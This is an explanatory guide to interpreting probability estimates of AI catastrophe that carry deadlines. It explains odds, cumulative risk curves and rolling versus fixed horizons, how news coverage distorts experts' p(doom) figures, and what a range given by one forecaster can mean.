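# How to read, convert and combine dated probability ranges in forecasts of catastrophic AI risk

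## What a probability with a deadline says

AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters often express the risk of an AI catastrophe as a percentage with a time limit. Suppose that one of them writes, at the end of 2026, that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 years. This example is invented, but it resembles a real forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, as Milmo reported in *AI 'godfather' shortens odds on tech wiping out humanity within decades* (2024). Comparing such a forecast with another, or converting it to a risk per year, takes care because the same words can express several different claims.

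The practice grew out of expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and books on long-range risk. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction through superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. They advised caution about the results, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. In a 2015 class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that pundits leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of what they predict, so nobody can check their predictions. Tournaments require entrants to state all three. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates. He put the chance of existential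 catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and at 1 in 10 from AI alone. In an interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord defended giving numbers by saying it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about "serious" risks without distinguishing one in a million from something far higher.

AI researchers asked each other for their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, often with no deadline and no agreed meaning of doom. The term reached a wide audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios noted that people inside AI labs can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a one in ten chance that their plane will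 crash.

### Probability as degree of belief

One family of theories identifies probability with frequency, so the probability of heads is the share of heads in a series of tosses. An AI catastrophe has never happened and offers no such series. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it will happen once or not at all, and its frequency will be one or zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes this as the problem of the single case. The frequentist Richard von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one particular person. Anyone who agrees should dismiss the 10 to 20% forecast as meaningless too, but they would also have to dismiss every statement about the chances in a single election. Von Mises defined probability only for infinite sequences, so on his theory "probability of death" has no meaning even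 for a million people.

The other main tradition treats a probability as a degree of belief, or credence. Augustus De Morgan described it that way in 1847, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the twentieth century. De Finetti tied it to betting. Your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Somebody with a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe by the end of 2056 regards ten cents as the fair price.

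Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so the usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would place the bet. Ramsey also showed that if a person's prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can put together a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the person loses whatever happens.

Consistency is a weak test of a set of credences, because one person can consistently put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 99%. Ramsey also wanted good habits of forming opinions: over many cases in which somebody says 15%, the event should happen about 15% of the time. Tournaments check this by waiting for the deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, pointed out that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a forecaster's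 record on other questions, or on smaller AI harms that leave people alive to check the forecasts.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and quoted Hinton calling such estimates gut feeling. That is a good reason not to treat 10 to 20% as a measurement, but the number still means something. Someone who puts the risk at 15% should accept precautions that someone who puts it at 0.01% would find absurd, and the two can argue about their reasons. But the figure deserves no more trust than the evidence and judgement of the person who gave it.

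### Odds

Odds express a credence as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, and 20% is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts odds back to a probability, so 1 to 9 is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. "One in ten" therefore means the same as "1 to 9", while "1 to 10" is slightly lower, about 9%.

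Probability and odds are nearly equal for small risks but diverge as the risk grows. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the probability and multiplies the odds by 2.25. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point but roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1, because the chance of avoiding the catastrophe halves. For this reason, some methods of combining forecasts use odds.

### The four parts of a forecast

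A complete forecast includes an event, any condition the forecaster assumes, a horizon (the period from a start date to a deadline) and a probability. The fictional forecaster gave only the horizon and the probability, so the reader has to infer the event and any condition.

Forecasts define "catastrophe" differently. In the 2008 survey, the median guess for superintelligent AI killing at least a million people was 10%, twice the guess for extinction. Ord estimates the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. He dates that loss to the point of no return rather than to the deaths, so a disaster that kills people in 2060 could still fall within a 2056 deadline if the point of no return came by then. The cause also needs a definition. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer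 MichaelA (2020) could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI covered only systems that seize power for themselves, or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

A probability can change a lot depending on its conditions. Ord reached 10% for AI by combining about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future in the transition. The 20% assumes that such a system arrives, so it is a conditional forecast, unlike the 10%. A journalist could quote either as Ord's view of the danger. Ord's total risk also rises from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 3 if the world carries on mostly ignoring the risks. Ord prefers the unconditional figure, because that is what a probability normally means and because "business as usual" is hard to define. So when a forecaster names no condition, the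 natural reading is that the number already allows for whatever people will do to prevent the disaster, though the forecaster may not have meant that.

The number may be less precise than it looks. Ord warns in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be three times higher or lower, so 1 in 10 could be anything from about 3% to 30%. MichaelA thought even this was surprisingly precise for the subject. The fictional forecaster's range of "10 to 20%" seems more candid, but it does not specify what kind of uncertainty it represents.

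### The curve behind the deadline

A probability of catastrophe "within 30 years" is cumulative, meaning it covers a catastrophe at any time before the deadline. The 30-year probability equals the 10-year probability plus the probability that the catastrophe happens between years 10 and 30. As the deadline moves later, the cumulative probability can therefore rise or stay level, but it cannot fall. It does not have to reach 100%, and may level off at 16%, for example, if the forecaster thinks that a world that gets through the dangerous period is safe.

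A person whose credences break this rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. For example, they might price the one-dollar ticket at 10 cents for a catastrophe by the end of 2036, 8 cents for one between then and the end of 2056, and 15 cents for one in either period. An opponent sells them the first two tickets for 18 cents and buys the third from them for 15. The payouts cancel whether or not a catastrophe happens, so the opponent keeps 3 cents.

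A forecast at one deadline fixes only one point on the curve, so two people can give the same forecast and still disagree about when the danger will come. Suppose two more fictional forecasters both give 15%, the middle of the range. Mara believes the danger lies in the next few years, while companies rush out systems they do not understand. Jon believes truly dangerous systems are decades away.

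| Catastrophe by the end of | Mara | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 2036 | 10% | 2% |
| 2046 | 14% | 7% |
| 2056 | 15% | 15% |
| 2066 | 16% | 25% |

Mara and Jon give the same probability for the next 30 years, but Mara's probability for the next five is twelve times Jon's. A reader given just the 2056 figure can infer only that the probability is at most 15% for any earlier deadline and at least 15% for any later one.

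Some forecasts have two deadlines. Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems act as the forecasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Two dates show more than one about how the probability rises over time, but Harford gives only upper limits, so the forecast probabilities could be anywhere below them.

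The curve shows what a forecaster believes on the day they draw it. According to Milmo, Hinton gave a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome before changing his estimate to 10 to 20%. That change replaced his old curve with a new one. A new curve may lie above or below the old one, so a forecaster who lowers an estimate from one year to the next is not being inconsistent.

The steepness of the curve helps determine the annual hazard, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Jon's curve climbs eight points between 2046 and 2056, but only 93% of histories reach 2046 unharmed, so the chance of catastrophe in that decade for those histories is a little higher than 8%. Mara's hazard is highest at the start and then falls, while Jon's keeps growing. Small hazards also add up over long periods. Ord uses this to argue that natural risks must be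 low, because if they had been 1% per century, humanity would have had almost no chance of lasting the 2,000 centuries that it has (the arithmetic gives about two in a billion).

### Fixed-date and rolling forecasts

A fixed-date forecast gives a deadline such as "by the end of 2056". A rolling forecast gives a period such as "within 30 years", counted from whenever someone makes the forecast. If both are made at the end of 2026, they cover the same 30 years. Ten years later, the fixed-date forecast has 20 years left to run, while the rolling forecast, if the forecaster repeats it, extends to the end of 2066.

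Suppose that no catastrophe has happened by then and that Mara and Jon have learned nothing else relevant. Mara had placed 10 of the original 15 points in the years that have passed safely. Dividing the remaining 5 points by the 90% chance Mara gave to getting this far without a catastrophe lowers Mara's probability for 2056 to about 6%. Jon had placed only 2 points in those years and still gives 13%. Their answers to the rolling question move in opposite directions: for the 30 years to 2066, Mara now gives about 7% and Jon 23%. A headline reporting that Jon's 30-year risk had jumped from 15% to 23% would be accurate, but most readers would think it reflected news about AI, when neither forecaster has changed their mind about anything.

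Careful writers and journalists both mix up the two forms. In the interview, Ord speaks of both "this century" and "the next 100 years", which in 2020 had end dates two decades apart. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes a researcher's forecast for "the next decade" and a few lines later gives it as a forecast for 2030. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) reports a danger "within the decade", which can mean within ten years or by the end of the 2020s.

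### Questions to put to a forecast, in order

Someone who meets the 10 to 20% forecast in a newspaper first has to find out which catastrophe the forecaster meant, what the forecast assumes and what day it counts from. The next step is to check whether the range shows one person's uncertainty or the answers of two different people. The reader also needs to know how the number was produced, since a reply to an interviewer and an entry in a tournament deserve different amounts of trust, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Only then does it make sense to convert the figure into a yearly rate, compare it with forecasts for other deadlines, combine it with them and report the result. An early mistake carries through to the result. For example, a reader who mistakes a ten-year forecast from late 2026 for one that ends with 2030 will calculate a yearly risk about two and a half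 times too high.

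## Writing out the full claim behind a quoted number

The first step in reading a forecast is to find the speaker's own words. A number in a newspaper has often passed through an interviewer's question, a reporter's summary and an editor's headline, any of which can alter the claim. The best source is the forecaster's own post or a full transcript, followed by a direct quotation, then a paraphrase, and last a headline or a list of famous people's p(doom)s. Sometimes the original words are in the news article itself. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, got the number wrong, but the article reproduced the researcher's post in full.

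The next step is to write out the event, any condition, the start date, the deadline and the number. If the number is a range, the reader also has to establish who or what differs between its two ends. Anything the speaker left out should be entered as "not stated". Some gaps are safe to fill by inference. For example, a forecast with no start date almost always counts from the day the person spoke. But an inference should be labelled as one, so that nobody later uses it in a calculation as if the forecaster had stated it.

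### Five forecasters' own words

The table gives the full claims behind widely quoted figures from five people. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger leads alignment science. Alex Turner is a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Geoffrey Hinton appears twice because he gave different deadlines in two interviews. None of them named a start date, so deadlines given as a number of years count from the day of the statement.

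| Speaker and date | Event | Condition | Deadline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | not stated | September 2036 | more than 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | human extinction | not stated | 2054 | 10 to 20% |
| Hinton, August 2026 | "doom", not defined | not stated | not stated | 10 to 20% |
| Amodei, earlier figure | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | not stated | 10 to 25% |
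| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | 25% |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | not stated | October 2036 | one in three |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | humanity destroyed or disempowered | no substantial deliberate slowdown | end of 2030 | about 50% |

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. Maxwell shows that Hubinger agreed that "AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Nearly everyone took "it" to mean AI killing everyone, which is the natural reading, though it could also mean AI becoming able to do so, which is more likely. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so the forecast is about future systems, and the 10% already accounts for the chance that nobody builds them in time. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic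 has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which helps explain the number but does not make the forecast conditional.

Hinton's 10 to 20% is harder to write out as a full claim because the outcome and deadline vary between sources. The 2024 version covered extinction within three decades. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton said "I often say 10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out" and gave no deadline. Scribner presents the August 2026 CNN version as Hinton's p(doom), also without a deadline, and notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In October 2026 the figure referred to extinction in the coming decades, a vague deadline, according to a Chinese account of a Guardian interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). At a public event described in Digital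 Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton gave 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years.

The CNN figure may not carry the 30-year deadline from 2024, because Hinton's views on timing had changed a great deal in between. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reported, he said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. His unchanged percentage could be consistent with this if 10 to 20% is the total risk over all time, because an earlier danger is not necessarily a bigger one. If the figure were tied to a deadline, we would expect it to have risen, since bringing the danger forward normally makes it likelier to arrive by any given date.

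The number may also be meant mainly as a warning. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had complained that it was based on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he gave a number to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to predict anything, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. On *Newsnight* he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and 1% a foolish one, but insisted that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Hinton does therefore rule out some numbers, but the exact ends of his range carry little information, and a yearly rate calculated from them to two decimal places would be falsely precise.

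Amodei's two figures are even less fully specified. Scribner paraphrases the first as a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Axios quotes the second as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei may have moved to the top of his earlier range, or the second figure may cover a broader event. "Really, really badly" could include a permanent dictatorship that kills few people, and a broader event would be expected to have a higher probability even if Amodei had not changed his mind. Without a deadline, readers also can't convert either figure into a rate.

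Turner gave the same number for two different claims within six weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, he wrote in a September essay that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three, with no time limit in that passage. In October he told a summit in India that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three. An AI could take over without killing everyone, and it could take over after 2036. So if AI would have to take over before it could kill everyone, both figures can be exactly right only if Turner is practically certain that any takeover will kill everyone within ten years. More likely, "one in three" is a round number that expresses a strong worry. Turner called it an intuitive judgement, not the output of a formal model. He also said the outcome "depends on what we do next", which doesn't make clear whether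 the figure averages over what people might do or assumes that they carry on as now.

Jurkovic's statement is the most complete of the five. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes at length from a public letter he wrote to his family on Thanksgiving. "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", he wrote, the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" is comparable to a coin toss. To calculate his unconditional forecast, a reader would also need to know how likely he thinks a slowdown is and how much risk he thinks would remain after one. If, to use invented numbers, he gave a slowdown a 30% chance and thought it would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Faisal does not report an estimate from Jurkovic for either input.

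The letter also forecasts a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. This event is much broader, since it includes any bad enough disruption of everyday life as well as an AI takeover, so plotting 5 to 20% and 50% on one curve would not show how fast Jurkovic thinks the risk of takeover grows.

### How reports change a claim

Hubinger's post was only a few sentences long, and within two days reporters had changed almost every part of it. Maxwell's headline has "10%" where Hubinger wrote ">10%". "More than 10%" is a lower limit, so someone who thinks the risk is 40% could have written the same post. Scribner went further and described the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance", which would also be true of a one-in-a-billion risk. Elon Musk's estimate also varied within a single outlet. Scribner gives a best guess of around 20%, while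 Axios says that Musk has put the risk "as high as 20%", which might be the top of a range.

Some news reports drop or shorten the deadline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in its headline and summary but left out the ten years. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) places Hubinger's risk "within the next decade" in its first sentence and "within the decade" in its second. If read as the end of the calendar decade, the second phrase covers less than half the time. The obvious source of the confusion is Coxon's post, which did use the shorter deadline. Fortune (2026) quoted Coxon saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", then gave Hubinger's figure for the next decade in the following paragraph. Coxon gave no probability.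 A reader who combined the two statements would get a forecast of more than 10% by 2030, which neither of them made.

"By 2030" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. Jurkovic avoided this by writing "before the end of 2030", but the Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) brought the ambiguity back. The two readings differ by a year, which is a quarter of the four-year period.

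The same headline also drops Jurkovic's condition, so a warning about what will happen without a slowdown reads as an unconditional forecast. Maxwell did the opposite with Hubinger's claim, which had no condition, by writing that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans "without proper safeguards". The added condition weakens the claim. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10%, thinks proper safeguards are as likely as not, and thinks safeguards would bring the risk down to 2%. Their estimate of the risk without safeguards must then be 18%, because the average of 2% and 18% is 10%. Reporting the overall 10% as the risk without safeguards would understate their view by almost half.

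Reporters distort the event more than any other part of the claim. Jurkovic's "destroyed or disempowered" became a "risk to humanity" in the Deccan Chronicle and a coin toss on "survival" in Faisal's headline, although people could lose all power and still survive. Axios wrote that other influential figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years, citing Hinton's 10 to 20% for extinction, Musk's 20% for "the risk" and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". That list makes extinction within ten years, extinction at an unstated date and a very bad outcome at an unstated date look like one claim with slightly different numbers. The four men appear to agree partly because the events are left vague.

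Reports can attribute a figure to the wrong person. 凤凰网 reported that Hinton, on *Newsnight*, largely agreed with an estimate by Coxon of more than 10% within ten years, but the estimate was Hubinger's. By late November Faisal was crediting Hinton with a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in ten years, most likely because of that interview. Anyone who then collects expert forecasts will find three people at about 10% within ten years, although only Hubinger made the estimate. Hinton called it reasonable, and Coxon never gave a number. Tracing each figure to its source prevents this double counting, which matters a good deal before averaging the forecasts.

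The verb used to report an estimate can also distort it. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both the "over" and the "next decade" in the headline. But in the browser tab title, a senior official "admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". "Admits" presents the estimate as a fact. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and another well-informed person could reach a different estimate from the same evidence.

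### When the percentage counts people

Careful research organisations make mistakes of this sort too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public what they expect from AI. In 2025 it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of a slow scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

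Readers pointed out two errors in the announcement. First, it left out that the panel had to say which of several scenarios would be closest to reality. A world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others without any cure for cancer, so the omission made the forecast sound bolder than it was. The second, more basic error was to treat a share of votes as a probability. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose each scenario when they looked back in December 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

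Two invented experts show how much an expected share can differ from a probability. One is sure that in 2030 the panel will split 23% for rapid, 28% for slow and 49% for something in between. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose rapid and a 77% chance that none will. Both would answer "23%" when asked for the expected share choosing rapid, but the first sees no chance that most panelists will choose it, while the second sees a 23% chance. At most, an expected share gives the probability that a panelist picked at random will choose the scenario, which is a different event from the scenario coming true.

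The institute corrected both its report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. That is clumsier and accurate. The same announcement contains another 23% of yet another kind: the share of experts who predicted that AI would master a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2030. So when a percentage comes from a survey, the reader has to check whether it is a probability that respondents gave, the share of respondents who gave some answer, or a share that respondents predicted. Headlines such as "23% of experts expect" and "experts see a 23% chance" are easy to swap by accident. (The wording of a survey question can also change the answers themselves, even when everybody reports them correctly.)

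### What differs between the two ends

A range may reflect disagreement between people, one person's uncertainty, or something else. The printed numbers look the same in every case, so only the surrounding text can show which is meant.

When a sentence has a plural subject, as in "researchers put the risk at 10 to 20%", the two ends of the range probably come from different people. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, published an extreme example in 2022. Eleven members estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe strikes before sufficiently advanced AI exists. Each member gave one figure, and the answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the members at the two ends disagreed about whether a takeover is likely. The group's combined figure, which leaves out the highest and lowest answers, was 25%. For the five members who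 had not been heavily involved in effective altruism (a movement that has long worried about AI) before joining, the combined figure was 14%, so part of the spread seems to come from people's backgrounds.

A range from the lowest answer to the highest also depends on how many people answered. Adding a twelfth member to Samotsvety could have widened the group's range but not narrowed it. A survey of a thousand people will usually have a wider range than a survey of ten from the same population, even though the people in the larger group are no less certain. One person's range can also be much narrower than the range of expert opinion. Hinton's 10 to 20% excludes the estimates of two people whom Scribner quotes in the same article: the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

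If the two ends of a range come from different people, the reader can ask which of them argued better or has the better record. The reader can't do that when one unsure person gave both ends, and can only ask what would make that person surer.

Sometimes the two ends of a range come from different calculations. An analyst might get 10% by multiplying the chances of each step towards catastrophe, and 20% by another method, such as looking at what happened when one group gained a large technological advantage over another. The text will normally name the methods or mention assumptions. Such a range shows how much the answer depends on which of the two methods is used. It may not cover other sources of error, because both calculations may leave out the same thing. If neither allows for governments stepping in, for example, the true figure could be well below 10%.

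Words such as "if", "without" and "depending on" point to a range made up of conditional forecasts for different scenarios, such as 10% if countries agree on strict rules and 20% if they do not. The overall risk is the midpoint, 15%, only if the two scenarios are equally likely. With a 90% chance of no agreement, it is 19%. Unlike with the other kinds of range, people can affect which end of a scenario range applies. A reader who mistakes this range for the forecaster's uncertainty will miss that it is an argument for the rules.

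Ranges across causes look similar but need different arithmetic. Scribner reproduces a chart of experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if businesses carry on as they are. The figures run from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, with cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. Any of these harms would count as an AI catastrophe, and more than one could occur, so the chance of at least one of the three cannot be below 21.5%. If they never occurred together, it would be their sum, about 55%. It would therefore be wrong to write that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 13 to 22%.

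A range may also come from an official vocabulary. British intelligence analysts, for instance, use "highly unlikely" for roughly 10 to 20%. An analyst who picks that phrase has chosen one band from a fixed list, and the committee that wrote the list set the band's limits. Readers can recognize such a range by its verbal label and by the same pair of numbers appearing in reports on unrelated subjects. The range is not evidence that the analyst considered 21% and rejected it, or that two analysts who used the phrase agree more closely than the width of the band.

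Some figures are only upper or lower bounds, such as "more than 10%", "at least one in ten" and "up to 20%". Hubinger's "more than 10%" could in principle mean anything from just over 10% to 100%, although a person who believed 90% would hardly put it that way. The usual mistake is to enter a bound in a spreadsheet as if it were a best guess. Entering 10% for Hubinger makes the average of several forecasts too low, and entering 20% for someone who said "up to 20%" makes it too high. Writing ">10%" in the cell at least prevents a program from averaging it unnoticed.

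The remaining possibility is that the range expresses one person's own uncertainty, which is probably what most people assume when a single forecaster gives a range. The signs are the use of "I" and open hesitation. In the Bartlett interview, Hinton rejected both the view that humans will always stay in control and the view that AI will certainly wipe them out, then said he did not know where in between to put the probability. Such a range can also describe how far an estimate might move in future. A member of Samotsvety gave 35% for a misaligned takeover by 2100 and could imagine ending up anywhere between 10 and 90% after more thought and discussion. Other ranges describe how much an estimate already varies from day to day. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI, noted that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what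 he was thinking about. Philosophers disagree about whether an unsure person has a single probability at all.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These are three points on one cumulative curve, each with a single probability. Shortening them to "between 2027 and 2045" could make them sound like a range around a prediction, and would leave out the 25% chance that it comes by 2027 and the 25% chance that it comes after 2045 or never. Hinton's probabilities and timelines are also easy to confuse, because he has used "10 to 20" for both a percentage and a number of years.

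### A template

Alexander made his list because somebody had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, and it starts by defining artificial general intelligence as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Few forecasters take that trouble, so the reader usually has to do it for them. The following sentences have a place for everything that the later calculations need:

> On *date*, *person or group* gave a probability of *number or range* that *event* would happen between *start date* and *deadline*, assuming *condition*. The range reflects *different people, calculations, scenarios or causes / a standard verbal category / a bound / the person's own uncertainty*. The wording comes from a *post, transcript, quotation, paraphrase or headline*.

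Each gap takes the speaker's words where possible, then an inference marked "probably", and otherwise "not stated". If the figure comes from a survey, "put the probability" may have to become "expected a share" or "answered yes". For Jurkovic the result is:

> On 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic gave a probability of about 50% that humanity will be destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development. The period probably starts on the date of the estimate. The estimate has no range. The wording comes from his public letter, as quoted by Faisal.

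And for Hinton on CNN:

> In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton put the probability of "doom" (probably human extinction) at 10 to 20%. The period probably starts on the day he gave the estimate, but no deadline or condition is stated. The range probably reflects his own uncertainty. The wording is Scribner's paraphrase, and Scribner also quotes Hinton calling such estimates a wild guess.

A reader can convert Jurkovic's forecast directly into a yearly risk, as long as they state its condition alongside the result. Hinton's forecast has no deadline, so it can't be converted to a yearly risk. Someone who needs a yearly figure from Hinton can use his earlier forecast from 2024, which does have a deadline, and date the result to 2024.

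## When one person gives a range: imprecise credence or uncertainty about an estimate

Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Owen, each say at the end of 2026 that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2056. They mean different things by the range. Owen believes that today's evidence supports one particular estimate, but he is unsure which. He finds every figure from 10 to 20% equally plausible. Ruth believes that the evidence rules out 5% and 40% but gives no reason to prefer any figure between 10 and 20% to any other, so she thinks choosing 15% would be arbitrary.

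Philosophers call Ruth's belief an imprecise credence. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce all model it as a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee. One member of Ruth's committee puts the risk at exactly 10%, another at exactly 20%, and others at every figure between. The model doesn't weight the members, so it gives no average probability. When Ruth learns something, each member updates separately.

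Owen is uncertain about which probability is right, which is called second-order uncertainty. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes it as a belief about the chances that the right estimate on the available evidence is 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. Unlike Ruth, Owen gives each possible estimate a weight.

If C is the catastrophe, Ruth's state is the set of all probability functions p for which 0.1 ≤ p(C) ≤ 0.2. Owen's state adds a weight w(p) to each p, with the weights summing to 1, so he always has a single credence, the sum of w(p) × p(C). Equal weights across the range give the midpoint, 15%. Putting 70% of the weight on an estimate of 10% and 30% on an estimate of 20% gives 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%.

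Some decision theorists think that everyone who gives a range is really in Owen's position. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him estimates from 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range always implies a point estimate. If two urns look identical, but the chance of drawing a red marble is 40% from one and 80% from the other, your chance of drawing red is 60%. Anyone who acts as if it were lower is giving extra weight to the 40% urn. This argument is decisive for Owen, but Ruth would reply that the urns get equal weight only because they are symmetrical, and that nothing similar fixes the weights for estimates of AI risk.

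Someone may also give a shaky range because they have an exact credence but can't identify it accurately. Levi insisted that this differs from Ruth's state. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of AI risk changed with his mood, might be in this position.

### The same bet for both

Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the catastrophe happens by the deadline, again ignoring the problem of collecting. Owen's credence is 15%, so at 15 cents he doesn't mind whether he buys, sells or does nothing. He buys at 14 cents and sells at 16. By the same reasoning, he supports a safety measure that is worth adopting only if the risk is above 14%.

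Ruth's committee disagrees about buying at 15 cents, because the member at 10% expects a buyer to lose 5 cents and the member at 20% expects a gain of 5 cents. Cutting the price to 14 cents changes these to a loss of 4 and a gain of 6, so the members still disagree. A discount that small would persuade anyone who was indifferent at 15 cents to buy. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguished being indifferent, which means having judged two options equally good, from being undecided, which means having made no such judgement. Ruth's committee agrees only outside the range, where every member would buy below 10 cents and sell above 20.

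Ruth needs a decision rule to act on prices inside the range, and the three best-known rules can disagree. Suppose she may buy one ticket at 14 cents, sell one at 16 cents, or do neither. The table shows her expected gain in cents.

| Option | If the risk is 10% | If it is 15% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 14 | −4 | +1 | +6 |
| Sell at 16 | +6 | +1 | −4 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

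- Maximin expected utility means choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Ruth does neither, because both trades have a worst case of −4.
- E-admissibility, the core of Levi's own rule, allows an option if at least one probability in the set makes it the best. Ruth may buy or sell but may not do neither, because at every probability one of the trades has a positive expected gain.
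- Maximality, one of the rules Walley discussed, allows an option unless some single alternative is better at every probability in the set. Ruth may do any of the three.

So a reader who knows that Ruth meant "10 to 20%" as a set can't tell what she would do at these prices or whether she would support the safety measure.

### Why refuse to pick a number

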